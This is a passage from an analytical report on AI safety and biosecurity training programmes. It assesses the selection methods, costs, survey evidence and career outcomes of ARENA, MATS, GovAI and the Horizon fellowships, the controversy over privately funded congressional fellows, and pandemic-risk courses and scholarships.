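ARENA's evidence on careers is much weaker than its evidence on skills. At the end of the eighth run, six participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. ARENA described the cohort's outcomes as "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool". Eight participants in the fifth run also had offers, and ARENA acknowledged that most of them already had the offers when they arrived and wanted to prepare for the work.

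Across the four runs, 18 of 110 participants had confirmed offers on the last day, and most of those offers predated the course. Three others were in hiring processes that they said came directly from being at ARENA. ARENA prematurely counted two of them as "counterfactual placements", though neither had been hired yet.

A survey on the last day will miss most of the effect on careers, since it can take months to find a job and some participants go back to finish a degree. Participants may also be at their most enthusiastic then. In ARENA's eighth run, average confidence that AI safety was the right field rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of ten. But eight of the 26 participants had come from jobs or fellowships in AI safety, so ARENA could hardly have brought them into the field, though it may have made them better at the work.

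Right after the 2023 run, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked ARENA whether it could recommend anyone. One participant was soon working on the OpenAI team that tests for dangerous capabilities, and another reached the last round of interviews at DeepMind. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact everyone again after about six months. In its call for applicants to the eighth run, ARENA listed the research programme MATS, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute among the places its alumni had gone, but did not say how many had gone to each. ARENA could use applicants who did well on its coding test but just missed a place as a comparison group, which the studies of AI Safety Camp and AGI Safety Fundamentals lacked.

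## MATS and mentored alignment research

MATS is a full-time fellowship in which people entering AI safety spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project under an experienced mentor, usually in Berkeley. Unlike ARENA's exercises, the projects address open questions, so fellows need someone who can tell them early whether a question is worth the time. The programme pays, houses and feeds them, and many stay on for a funded extension. It began at Stanford in 2021 with a single mentor. The summer 2026 cohort, with 100 mentors and 120 fellows, was the largest so far, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

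### A trial at Stanford

In the autumn of 2021 SERI, the Stanford initiative that also ran a summer fellowship, spent six weeks testing the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme. Its founders were full-time Stanford students, according to Asya Bergal. Evan Hubinger, who had helped test AGI Safety Fundamentals earlier that year, mentored all the participants. SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* describes the final task. Each participant chose a piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post, from a list Hubinger had picked, then explained and extended it in a post of their own. Hubinger used these posts to decide who would go on to do new research with a mentor. SERI expected 10 to 15 posts, and asked researchers who liked one to consider mentoring its author.

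Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for this first round. It then recommended just over $1 million for the second cohort (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*). If that cohort was the 31 people who came in the summer of 2022, the grants amounted to about $32,500 per person, a little more than the roughly $29,000 per fellow at ERA. Another $457,380 followed in October 2022 to run part of the programme in London with Conjecture, an AI company (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*).

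Ryan Kidd joined the pilot as a participant while finishing a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland. During the research phase, with John Wentworth as his mentor, he sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve the programme, and they invited him to join the team. Kidd has led MATS since late 2022 with Christian Smith, who studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford and had organised other educational programmes. MATS now lists both as co-founders. Kidd became chief executive in 2026, and Smith is now chief operating officer. MATS is no longer part of Stanford, and its initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.

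### Choosing mentors, then fellows

MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows. In the winter of 2023–24, its leaders considered how much a researcher's agenda might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of it, and how the researcher would otherwise spend the time. They wanted a variety of approaches in case some failed. The mentors then chose their own fellows, since the leaders thought mentors could best judge who would be useful on their projects.

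Applicants had to answer questions set by each mentor, and Kidd, Warlop and Smith warned in *SERI MATS Program* (2022) that these were "potentially hard". According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 15% of that winter's 429 applicants got in, but the rate ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor. The organisers knew that the hard questions would put off some promising people, but they would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant", because a weak one would use up a mentor's time.

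By the summer of 2026, MATS was receiving too many applications for mentors to read, so it introduced a central review in which language models screened out clearly unsuitable applicants and scored the rest against written criteria. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached the mentors, who ranked 189 of them, and 126 (5.7% of all applicants) received offers. MATS bars applicants from using language models to write their applications unless a form or test permits it.

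It is doubtful how well these selection methods identify good researchers. MATS (2026) compared earlier fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. Applicants who scored high on a general programming test were much more likely to be admitted, but among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of their work. Mentors rate only the people they accept, so the test may still have kept out some who would have struggled. MATS recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

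### Study, research and an extension

The early cohorts began with five or six weeks of online study, so that everyone would know the main arguments before arriving in Berkeley. In the winter of 2023–24, most fellows went straight to research, and MATS replaced the preparatory course with weekly discussions during the programme, on questions such as how hard alignment is and what AI companies are doing. The median fellow attended four of the seven, and more than half wanted fewer. MATS planned to make the discussions optional.

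Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, kept a longer preparation period and used it to select fellows. He took 30 people for about a month of remote lectures, reading groups and pair programming, ending in a two-week research sprint. He chose ten to continue to Berkeley, mainly based on their work in the sprint. Choosing people this way takes a lot of resources, but it tests them on the work they would be doing as fellows.

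The research phase that winter lasted ten weeks. Fellows worked at Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley, where many also lived. Halfway through, they each submitted a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how it would help, and at the end they each gave a ten-minute talk. Half the fellows reported two hours or less of contact with their mentor each week. About half of the talks were on interpretability, more than MATS wanted. MATS had about 60 fellows in a field it estimated at 500 technical researchers, so its choice of mentors could influence what the whole field worked on.

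Like ERA, MATS uses research managers to save mentors' time. In late 2023 a staff member began meeting each of Ethan Perez's fellows weekly to ask how the project was going and what was holding it up, then sent Perez a summary. Perez found that these summaries gave him almost all the value of individual check-ins, and MATS extended the arrangement to the other mentors. The median fellow thought it increased what they got done by 10%, and some mainly valued having someone to talk to. MATS now has at least 25 research managers, or about one for every five fellows in its largest cohort.

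Ten weeks is seldom long enough to finish a paper, so fellows can apply for an extension, during which they see their mentors less and make more decisions themselves. In 2024, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants for four months in London, in Berkeley or online. Fellows generally had to get their own grants, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, and MATS treated getting one as an outside opinion on their research. According to MATS, about three quarters published something by the end. The extension now lasts six months, with a possible six more, and MATS arranges $7,680 a month for stipends and housing, plus computing costs, according to its *Summer 2022*. MATS has accepted about 80% of recent applicants.

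### Why mentors' time limits growth

The people best qualified to mentor alignment research are busy with their own research. In the winter of 2023–24, 95% of mentors reported that taking on one more fellow would take time from their own projects. BlueDot could expand by hiring teaching fellows to lead discussions of a fixed set of readings, but a MATS mentor has to judge whether an unfinished idea is promising, and few people in a young field have the experience to do that.

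Money has sometimes been the tighter limit. That same winter MATS couldn't afford all the fellows its mentors wanted, so it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, which made room for about 18 more people. It had asked alumni how little they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. MATS acknowledged that this survey missed anyone who hadn't joined because the stipend was too low. It has since reversed the cut and now offers $19,200 for 12 weeks, or about $6,400 a month, which is the old rate of $40 an hour, not adjusted for inflation.

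| Cohort | Applicants | Share admitted | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | – | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | – | – | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 15% | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 5.7% | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

MATS grew by recruiting more mentors, and the number of fellows per mentor fell. The last row makes this drop look somewhat larger than it was, because many mentors now share fellows. In the largest group, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects in the first week. A project there may then have several mentors, some much less involved than others.

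Some of the new mentors are former fellows. Jesse Hoogland was a fellow in the winter of 2022–23, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*, and a mentor a year later. Marius Hobbhahn, from the same cohort, then started Apollo Research and later supervised a fellow who is now a research manager at MATS. Training mentors this way is slow, but it eases the shortage.

Applications to MATS rose fivefold between the winter of 2023–24 and the summer of 2026, while places only doubled. In 2026 MATS added an autumn fellowship, bringing the total to three a year, and introduced tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations (MATS).

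### What alumni reported in 2024

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. At the time, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are wrong). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, so 78% were in the field by this measure.

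The 49% figure is the more reliable one. Independent research can mean a well-funded project or an unpaid wait between jobs, and the survey did not distinguish between them. When describing their current work, one respondent mentioned a project at AI Safety Camp, which is supposed to come before MATS. Another had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short grants too stressful. Even so, 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews, and most of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

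MATS also reported that 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common publication was a post on the web forum LessWrong, which 45% had written. When asked about MATS's role, 78% said their published work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Combining the two answers obscures how strong the effect was, because someone who thinks they would very likely have written the post anyway can still honestly answer "possibly". Only 10% said MATS brought publication forward by more than six months, and only 8% thought it made the work much better.

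Respondents rated their peers slightly above their mentors. Of the 72, 82% called the other fellows a significant part of the programme's value or the most valuable part, compared with 72% for mentorship. The difference is about seven people, and mentors deserve some credit for the peers because they select the fellows. Mentors who disappointed their fellows usually had very little time or little mentoring experience. Good company, which fellows at Cambridge and Stanford also valued, costs a programme much less than senior researchers' time. But 15% of respondents made none of the kinds of connection that the survey listed.

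MATS asked alumni whether the programme had made any outcome worse. Many said no, but some described drawbacks. One engineer thought they would have improved more by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another said that being away had strained their relationship with their doctoral supervisor. A third had gone into technical research because of MATS and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing. One found the experience slightly negative overall and left feeling that they had no place in AI safety, though they wondered whether that was useful to know.

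Few respondents reported capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. MATS first put the share at 7%, then corrected it to 1.4%, or one person in 72, after finding that it had included people outside the survey's scope. Two more eligible alumni reported capabilities work in September 2024, after MATS had collected its data. Including them raises the share to three in 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out other late responses. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of these two also worked on alignment. Alumni on safety teams at AI companies mostly counted themselves under alignment, and people in the field disagree about whether such jobs make AI safer.

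### The 85 who did not answer

Of the 72 alumni who replied, 56 were working on alignment in some way. If those 72 were 46% of all alumni, there were about 157 in total. The share of all alumni working on alignment also depends on what the roughly 85 who did not reply were doing.

| Share of the 85 working on alignment | Share of all 157 |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 63% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 78% |
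| All | 90% |

The 36% figure is a lower bound, and is as hard to believe as Arb's worst case for AI Safety Camp. The 78% figure is probably too high, because people who have left AI safety have less reason to answer questions about it, and people still looking for work may not want to. If half of the non-respondents were in the field, the share would be 63%, which seems more plausible than either figure. The lower bound drops to 22% if only people with jobs or internships are counted.

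A smaller follow-up gives some support for a lower figure. About five months after the 2024 extension, 18 of its 36 fellows responded to a survey or interview. Of these, 61% were working full time on AI safety, 22% were doing some related work, and three people (17%) had no job or other paid position. Most had wanted to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. MATS had selected these fellows twice, first for the programme and then for the extension, so one might have expected better results. However, five months is a short time to find a job, and MATS regarded the unemployment as partly a failure of its own career support.

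### Newer figures from 2025 and 2026

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. By then about 450 people had been through the programme, so the response rate was probably no more than 27%, well below the 2024 rate. Even if every respondent worked in the field, that would show only that at least 27% of all alumni did, so the survey cannot narrow the range. MATS treats the survey result as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to answer.

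The published results also have problems. Among the 18 respondents from the latest group, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. Hardly anyone has two such jobs, so these columns probably don't show where people worked. The answers about how MATS had helped are easier to interpret. The most common was greater research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). A stronger CV and a reference help someone get a job, but may do so partly at the expense of another qualified applicant.

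MATS's published figures are higher and cover more people. In 2025 MATS said that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security. By late 2026 its website gave 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. The fall may just mean that the newest alumni have had less time to find work, and the wording of the claim also changed slightly.

MATS does not explain how it arrived at either number. In 2024 it said it was separately looking up where each alum worked, since this is usually public. If the 75% comes from such a search and counts alumni MATS could not find as outside the field, it is much better evidence than either survey, and the true share for all alumni is far above 36%. If MATS left those alumni out, the figure has the same problem as a survey with missing answers. MATS could settle this by publishing its method and the number of alumni it could not find. Until then,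 it is reasonable to believe that well over half of MATS alumni work in the field, but MATS has not shown that the 75% is more accurate than the 78%.

### What fellows would have done instead

Some MATS fellows would probably have worked on alignment without the programme, so even an exact count of alumni in the field would not show what share of fellows MATS brought into it. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows how they would probably have spent the winter otherwise. The most common answer was alignment research without a mentor (24%), and another 13% expected to do alignment research with one, so up to 37% would have been working on alignment anyway. Another 21% would have been at a technology company doing something else, and 13% would have been taking classes.

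These answers describe only what the fellows would otherwise have done that winter. Someone who would have spent it writing ordinary software might still have moved into AI safety a year later, and someone who would have been researching alone might have given up. The fellows were also strong candidates whom other programmes might have accepted. One said they would have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme in Berkeley, or returned to their doctoral research if Astra had not existed either.

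The 63 people MATS waitlisted in 2026 would make a better comparison group than ordinary rejected applicants, because they had passed the same screening as the fellows and impressed at least one mentor. The comparison would still be imperfect, because MATS encourages them to reapply and some will get into a later cohort, and because the mentors presumably ranked them lower for a reason. But MATS already has everyone's application data, and in two years it could look up both groups' careers in the same way.

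## Fellowships in AI policy and governance

AI policy fellowships pay people to study how governments and companies should handle AI, or to work on this inside a government office or think tank. People going into policy need to learn how government works, which is hard to do from outside, and to find a first employer willing to risk hiring them, whereas MATS fellows mostly need a mentor who can judge an unfinished idea. The governance readings in AGI Safety Fundamentals could introduce the arguments in a few weeks, but they couldn't provide a route into government jobs, such as those in the Senate.

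In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot, who later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He found that many applicants knew AI well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot tried to advise the technical applicants but knew of few programmes to send them to, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluator's profile for donors, describes government hiring as slow and hard to navigate, with much lower pay than technical people can earn in business. It puts the share of new AI PhDs who enter government at under 1%.

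The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers a few months of supervised research, while the Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for a year or two in a policy job. The table gives the current terms, taken from GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* and Horizon's advertisement for its 2027 cohort.

| | GovAI | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months | One to two years, after ten weeks of part-time training |
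| Workplace | GovAI's London office | A federal agency, congressional office or think tank in Washington |
| Work | A research project the fellow chooses | Whatever the fellow and host agree on |
| Salary | £12,000 in total, from GovAI | $78,000 to over $190,000 a year, from Horizon |
| Foreign applicants | GovAI can sponsor a visa | Must already be eligible to work in the US |

Similar programmes now exist in other places and professions. Talos Network trains people for AI policy work in Europe and, as Clay notes in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, prioritises placements over research. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had its own fellows by 2024, and one from that year now manages responsible-AI programmes at Microsoft. Tarbell places its fellows in journalism.

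### Three months of research at GovAI

GovAI began around 2016, as its director recalls in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It published its first research agenda in 2018 and became a non-profit in 2021. It had research fellows by summer 2022, when Di Cooke, a former fellow, started a placement in Washington. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up* described the programme as being for people early in their careers. The fellowship now also takes experienced professionals, and sometimes changes the terms for senior candidates.

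Applicants send a written application, and those who pass take a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. GovAI then pays the remaining candidates to complete a work test from home, after which it holds interviews and checks references. It looks for clear, even-handed writing, useful knowledge, good judgement about which questions are worth pursuing, and a serious interest in a career in AI governance. The work test is probably the most informative stage because it can resemble the work fellows will do, unlike the general programming test from which MATS learned little about the people it admitted. By asking for serious interest in the career, GovAI also favours people who have largely decided on the field before they arrive.

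Each fellow has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or network and spends the first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal. Fellows may produce a report, a journal article, a newspaper opinion piece or a blog post, depending on the intended readers. Hamish Low, for example, studied Britain's AI sovereignty and its strategy for computing power, according to IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows*. Fellows also attend weekly seminars and comment on one another's drafts. Mistakes are harder to spot in policy research than in ARENA's coding exercises. A supervisor who knows the institutions is especially valuable because a fellow can write a persuasive paper about a rule that no ministry could enforce.

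In 2025, a record 74 people took part in the fellowship, and GovAI ran cohorts in both London and Washington for the first time. Another Washington cohort ran from June to August 2026, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). That summer GovAI also offered a track for people who don't want to be researchers. The announcement, *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who work with policymakers among those the field most needs. If so, spending three months writing a paper may not be the best preparation for many of the jobs now open.

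GovAI reports that in 2025 alumni went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute. These examples don't show how likely an applicant is to get such a job. A longer list, which includes the National Security Council and the White House science office, is harder to interpret because GovAI combines alumni with affiliates and staff, some of whom may have held those posts before joining GovAI. Some fellows move to another temporary position first. Low went on to the IAPS fellowship, and Cooke to a placement that Open Philanthropy paid for.

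### From Open Philanthropy's trial to Horizon

Open Philanthropy took the first applications for its Technology Policy Fellowship in September 2021. It agreed to incubate the project because Zwetsloot, who ran it, had not yet set up a non-profit. The first 15 fellows started their placements in the summer of 2022, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. According to Open Philanthropy's list of the class, ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress.

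Open Philanthropy spent $2,869,940 on this class, or about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some of the hosts and the cost of running the programme. That is roughly six times the cost of a MATS fellow in 2022. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the money went to paying people for a full-time job, which MATS does not do.

Max Katz had the kind of background that Zwetsloot had struggled to find when hiring. Katz had a doctorate in physics and had helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers while working at the chip company NVIDIA, then joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich to work on technology and energy. But several members of the class already knew Washington well. Joseph Keller had directed congressional and federal relations for the American Psychological Association. Jess Rogers, a lawyer specialising in arms control, had worked at the State Department.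 Krystal Jackson returned to the CSET project where she had been a fellow. The fellowship may have moved these people towards AI and biosecurity or into better jobs, but it did not bring them into policy.

After the first round, Zwetsloot moved the programme into Horizon, a new non-profit. Fellows learn who the main players in Washington are and how to write for policymakers. They and possible hosts then interview each other, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Fellows can spend a year in one kind of office and then move to another. Brian O'Neil, who had just finished a master's degree on biological threats, was to begin at a security think tank in June 2025 and then move to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*.

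In 2023 most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot wanted the pay high enough that people could afford to join, but not so high that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The top of the range has since risen to more than $190,000, probably because Horizon now recruits senior candidates as well.

### Where Horizon's fellows went

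The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed more than 80 people between 2022 and early 2026, when it was training and placing another 35, its largest cohort so far. In a job advertisement from that time, Horizon gave its placement rate as 100% and said that "a large majority of alumni" stay in policy and public service.

The perfect placement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because Horizon pays the salary and few offices that lack technical staff would turn down a free expert. Jobs after the fellowship are better evidence, because the employer then has to fund the position. When Horizon had placed just over 50 people, Founders Pledge reported that everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service. Horizon's more recent wording suggests that a few have since left, as one would expect with more alumni and more time.

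Founders Pledge also interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. It didn't say how many fellows it interviewed or how it chose them, and it was recommending Horizon to donors. Even so, it thought it was too early to judge Horizon's effect on careers with any confidence.

The effect is easier to believe for someone like Katz than for Keller or Rogers, since an engineer with no political contacts would find it hard to arrange a year in a senator's office without help. But other programmes also bring people into government. TechCongress, which places technologists with members and committees of Congress, sent a 16th cohort of 15 people in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Keller had earlier held a government fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).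 Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Some of Horizon's fellows would probably have reached Washington through one of these programmes.

### The argument over private money

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was then leading Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three main allies on the subject, Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. Richard Blumenthal, an influential member of the Judiciary Committee, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*).

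Some critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Many of Politico's sources objected to the arrangement itself as a conflict of interest, because the funder, Open Philanthropy, had strong views on AI and ties to companies that Congress might regulate. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Lazzaro writes that the practice is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay the salaries of people working in government.

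Lazzaro also called the influence covert, but in 2022 Open Philanthropy had published the name, background and host of each fellow in the first class.

Zwetsloot replied the following month in the interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Zwetsloot said that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the beginning, and that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and turned down donors who wanted to use the fellowship to get particular policies. Zwetsloot also said that some fellows from AI companies were quite critical of their old employers because of what they had seen there.

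In 2021, Open Philanthropy said more bluntly that it wanted more people working in areas where US policy overlapped with its longtermist priorities, and it asked applicants to explain how their interests and plans fitted its goals. Horizon now says it does not screen for ideological alignment. Its response to the critics deals mainly with whether anyone tells fellows what to do, but a funder has little need to instruct fellows if it helps choose people who share its concerns.

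The fellows did not all share one agenda. In the first class, Michael Yang joined a project on equity in government technology, and Jackson had worked on bias in AI. Critics expected the programme to neglect present-day harms of this sort. Some later fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

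That article nevertheless revived the complaint in 2025, this time over export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support them. Horizon's profiles described one fellow's work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as supporting export controls, and another fellow had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. In August Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to put its staff in positions where they might write AI laws.

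Horizon told the newspaper that its donors, like its fellows, "span the ideological spectrum". The largest publicly known early gifts came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who gave $11.8 million through Good Ventures in 2023, on top of Open Philanthropy's original grant. In 2024 the largest sums, $7.5 million and $3.4 million, came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both manage giving accounts for other people, so the tax filings don't reveal the original donors, and outsiders can't check how far Horizon still depends on one source.

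### How much the fellows changed policy

Open Philanthropy paid to place fellows in offices that were working on AI rules, and at least two fellows worked directly on a policy that many effective altruists favour. But neither Lazzaro nor the Washington Examiner identified a clause that a fellow wrote, or a position that an office changed on a fellow's advice. Banks may already have wanted tighter limits on chip sales and chosen a fellow who could help. National-security hawks support export controls for their own reasons, so a Republican senator could easily have introduced the same bill without Horizon. His office has not commented, which is not evidence either way.

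Horizon's fellows probably still have some influence on lawmakers. Horizon asks donors for money on the grounds that lawmakers lack technical knowledge and its fellows can supply it. If that is true, the fellows' advice must sometimes affect what lawmakers do. When only one adviser in an office understands AI, and nobody else there does, that adviser can shape a bill by choosing which problems to explain first. The Washington Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices where Horizon has placed fellows. This makes a party-political motive less plausible, but a funder that wanted lasting AI legislation would also want support from both parties.

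The sums were small by Washington's standards. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. However, fellows work inside the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

When the Chronicle asked for highlights of the first year, Zwetsloot's concrete example was a fellow who had helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free COVID tests and masks. The fellow worked in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

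## Courses and fellowships on pandemic risk

Governments were training people to investigate outbreaks long before effective altruists began running courses and fellowships on catastrophic pandemics in the early 2020s.

### Training that already existed

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, has run the Epidemic Intelligence Service, a two-year fellowship for physicians, scientists, veterinarians and nurses, since 1951. Fellows study epidemiology for about four weeks, then work at the CDC or in a state or local health department, where each must join a field investigation. *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles* (So, Winquist and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 85% of recent graduates went straight into public health work.

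So and colleagues also listed the 353 people who had held any of five kinds of leadership post, mostly between 2000 and 2016, and found that 185 of them (52%) were alumni. The share was 35% among state epidemiologists and 90% among the officers whom the CDC posts to health departments. Most of the researchers worked for the CDC. They started from the posts, so they did not measure the share of alumni who became leaders, which could be far lower than 52%. But they could name the posts in advance, because American states employ a chief epidemiologist whether or not anyone runs a fellowship. Such a list would be much harder to draw up for work on catastrophic pandemics.

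The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship (ELBI) is closer to what effective altruists later built. It began in 2012 and is part-time, so fellows keep their jobs. Over ten months they attend a workshop near Washington, another abroad and a symposium with alumni, with travel and lodging paid, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship*. Applicants need a graduate degree, a place on a doctoral programme or three years of relevant work. Open Philanthropy began funding ELBI in 2016 with a three-year grant. The Johns Hopkins centre, then called the UPMC Center for Health Security (2016), planned to spend part of the grant on more events and a stronger alumni network.

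ELBI accepted 25 of more than 270 applicants for 2026, or about 9%, according to the Johns Hopkins announcement *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025). Judging by their listed employers, ten of the 25 worked for a government, the European Commission or the World Health Organization. ELBI can introduce such people to one another, though it can hardly bring them into biosecurity. It also admitted four researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute between 2019 and 2022. One of them, Greg Lewis, was in the same class as staff from the FBI and the US Army's institute for infectious diseases.

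Universities had a separate aim, to stop biologists from causing harm by accident or carelessness. *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion*, by Millett, Dando and Shang, traces this work to a series of 90 seminars in 13 countries that began in 2005. More than 6,000 people had taken a free online course from the University of Bath by early 2024. Yet in a 2022 survey about a student competition in synthetic biology, only 41% of respondents understood the term "dual-use", which describes research that people could also misuse. Millett and colleagues consider the efforts fragmented and their lasting effect hard to assess.

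### A different job market from AI safety

Many employers in biosecurity ask for a medical degree or a doctorate in microbiology, which take years to earn. Training programmes in biosecurity therefore had to pay for these qualifications, or find people who already had them and interest them in the worst pandemics. In AI safety, by contrast, a good programmer can learn enough at ARENA in a month to start on small research projects.

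*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a recent recruitment essay by someone who supports student groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimates that about 160 people work full time on engineered pandemics and similar threats to humanity's survival. 80,000 Hours counted more than a thousand people in AI safety in 2025. Public health as a whole employs far more people than either field, so someone who doesn't get a specialised pandemic job can still do useful work on ordinary outbreaks. In AI, the obvious second choice is a technology company, where the work may involve making AI more capable.

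A member of staff at 80,000 Hours counted the biosecurity jobs on its board in 2025 by the experience they required.

| Experience | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Entry-level, or entry-level to junior | 44 |
| Junior (1–4 years), or junior to mid-career | 100 |
| Mid-career (5–9 years), or mid-career to senior | 93 |
| Senior (10 years or more) | 40 |
| Several levels | 10 |

Half of the 287 jobs were nominally open to people with less than five years' experience. The count was a reply to a young job-seeker who had complained that biosecurity has little room for beginners. The job-seeker answered that many of the junior posts also accept senior candidates or require a master's degree or doctorate, and doubted that more than five or ten of the entry-level openings were realistic for someone without a PhD. There were exceptions, such as an engineering job at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic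 defences, that asked for two years' experience and did not require a postgraduate degree. Another reader suggested checking who actually got the jobs to settle the matter, but nobody had.

The recruitment essay makes the field sound much more welcoming. It describes a shortage of people as the main constraint and encourages readers without a biology background to start organisations, though it also describes the community as geared towards people who are mid-career or later. Both accounts can be true if the field lacks experienced staff and founders but has more than enough beginners. A short course for undergraduates does little to fix that shortage unless someone then supports them through years of further training.

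### Courses and scholarships in the early 2020s

By late 2022 EA Cambridge was running a biosecurity seminar alongside AGI Safety Fundamentals, according to *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)*. BlueDot Impact's later version, Biosecurity Fundamentals: Pandemics, kept the AI course's design, including the final project. *On-Ramps Into Biosecurity*, a guide for newcomers, lists the course as a way to learn about the subject and its second part as a first project.

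The readings covered government much more than Ngo's AI syllabus did. *Biosecurity Fundamentals*, a podcast of the course material, includes the US State Department's assessment of which countries keep their arms-control promises and introductions to the treaty that bans biological weapons. Another reading describes how Vietnam had reported 35 COVID deaths by the end of 2020, while Britain had 90,000.

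Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy had been paying for longer training. In 2018 it gave a total of five interns, master's students and doctoral students about $570,000 over three years, or $114,000 each (Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*). Another $1.4 million followed for 2019–20. The largest dated award was $2.4 million in January 2022 (Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Biosecurity Scholarships (2022)*), and Good Ventures' *Early-Career Funding for GCBRs* lists a further $986,000 that month. Two smaller awards followed, $352,000 in November 2022 and $520,000 in January 2023, the latter listed in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Fellowships*. The six awards total about $6.3 million.

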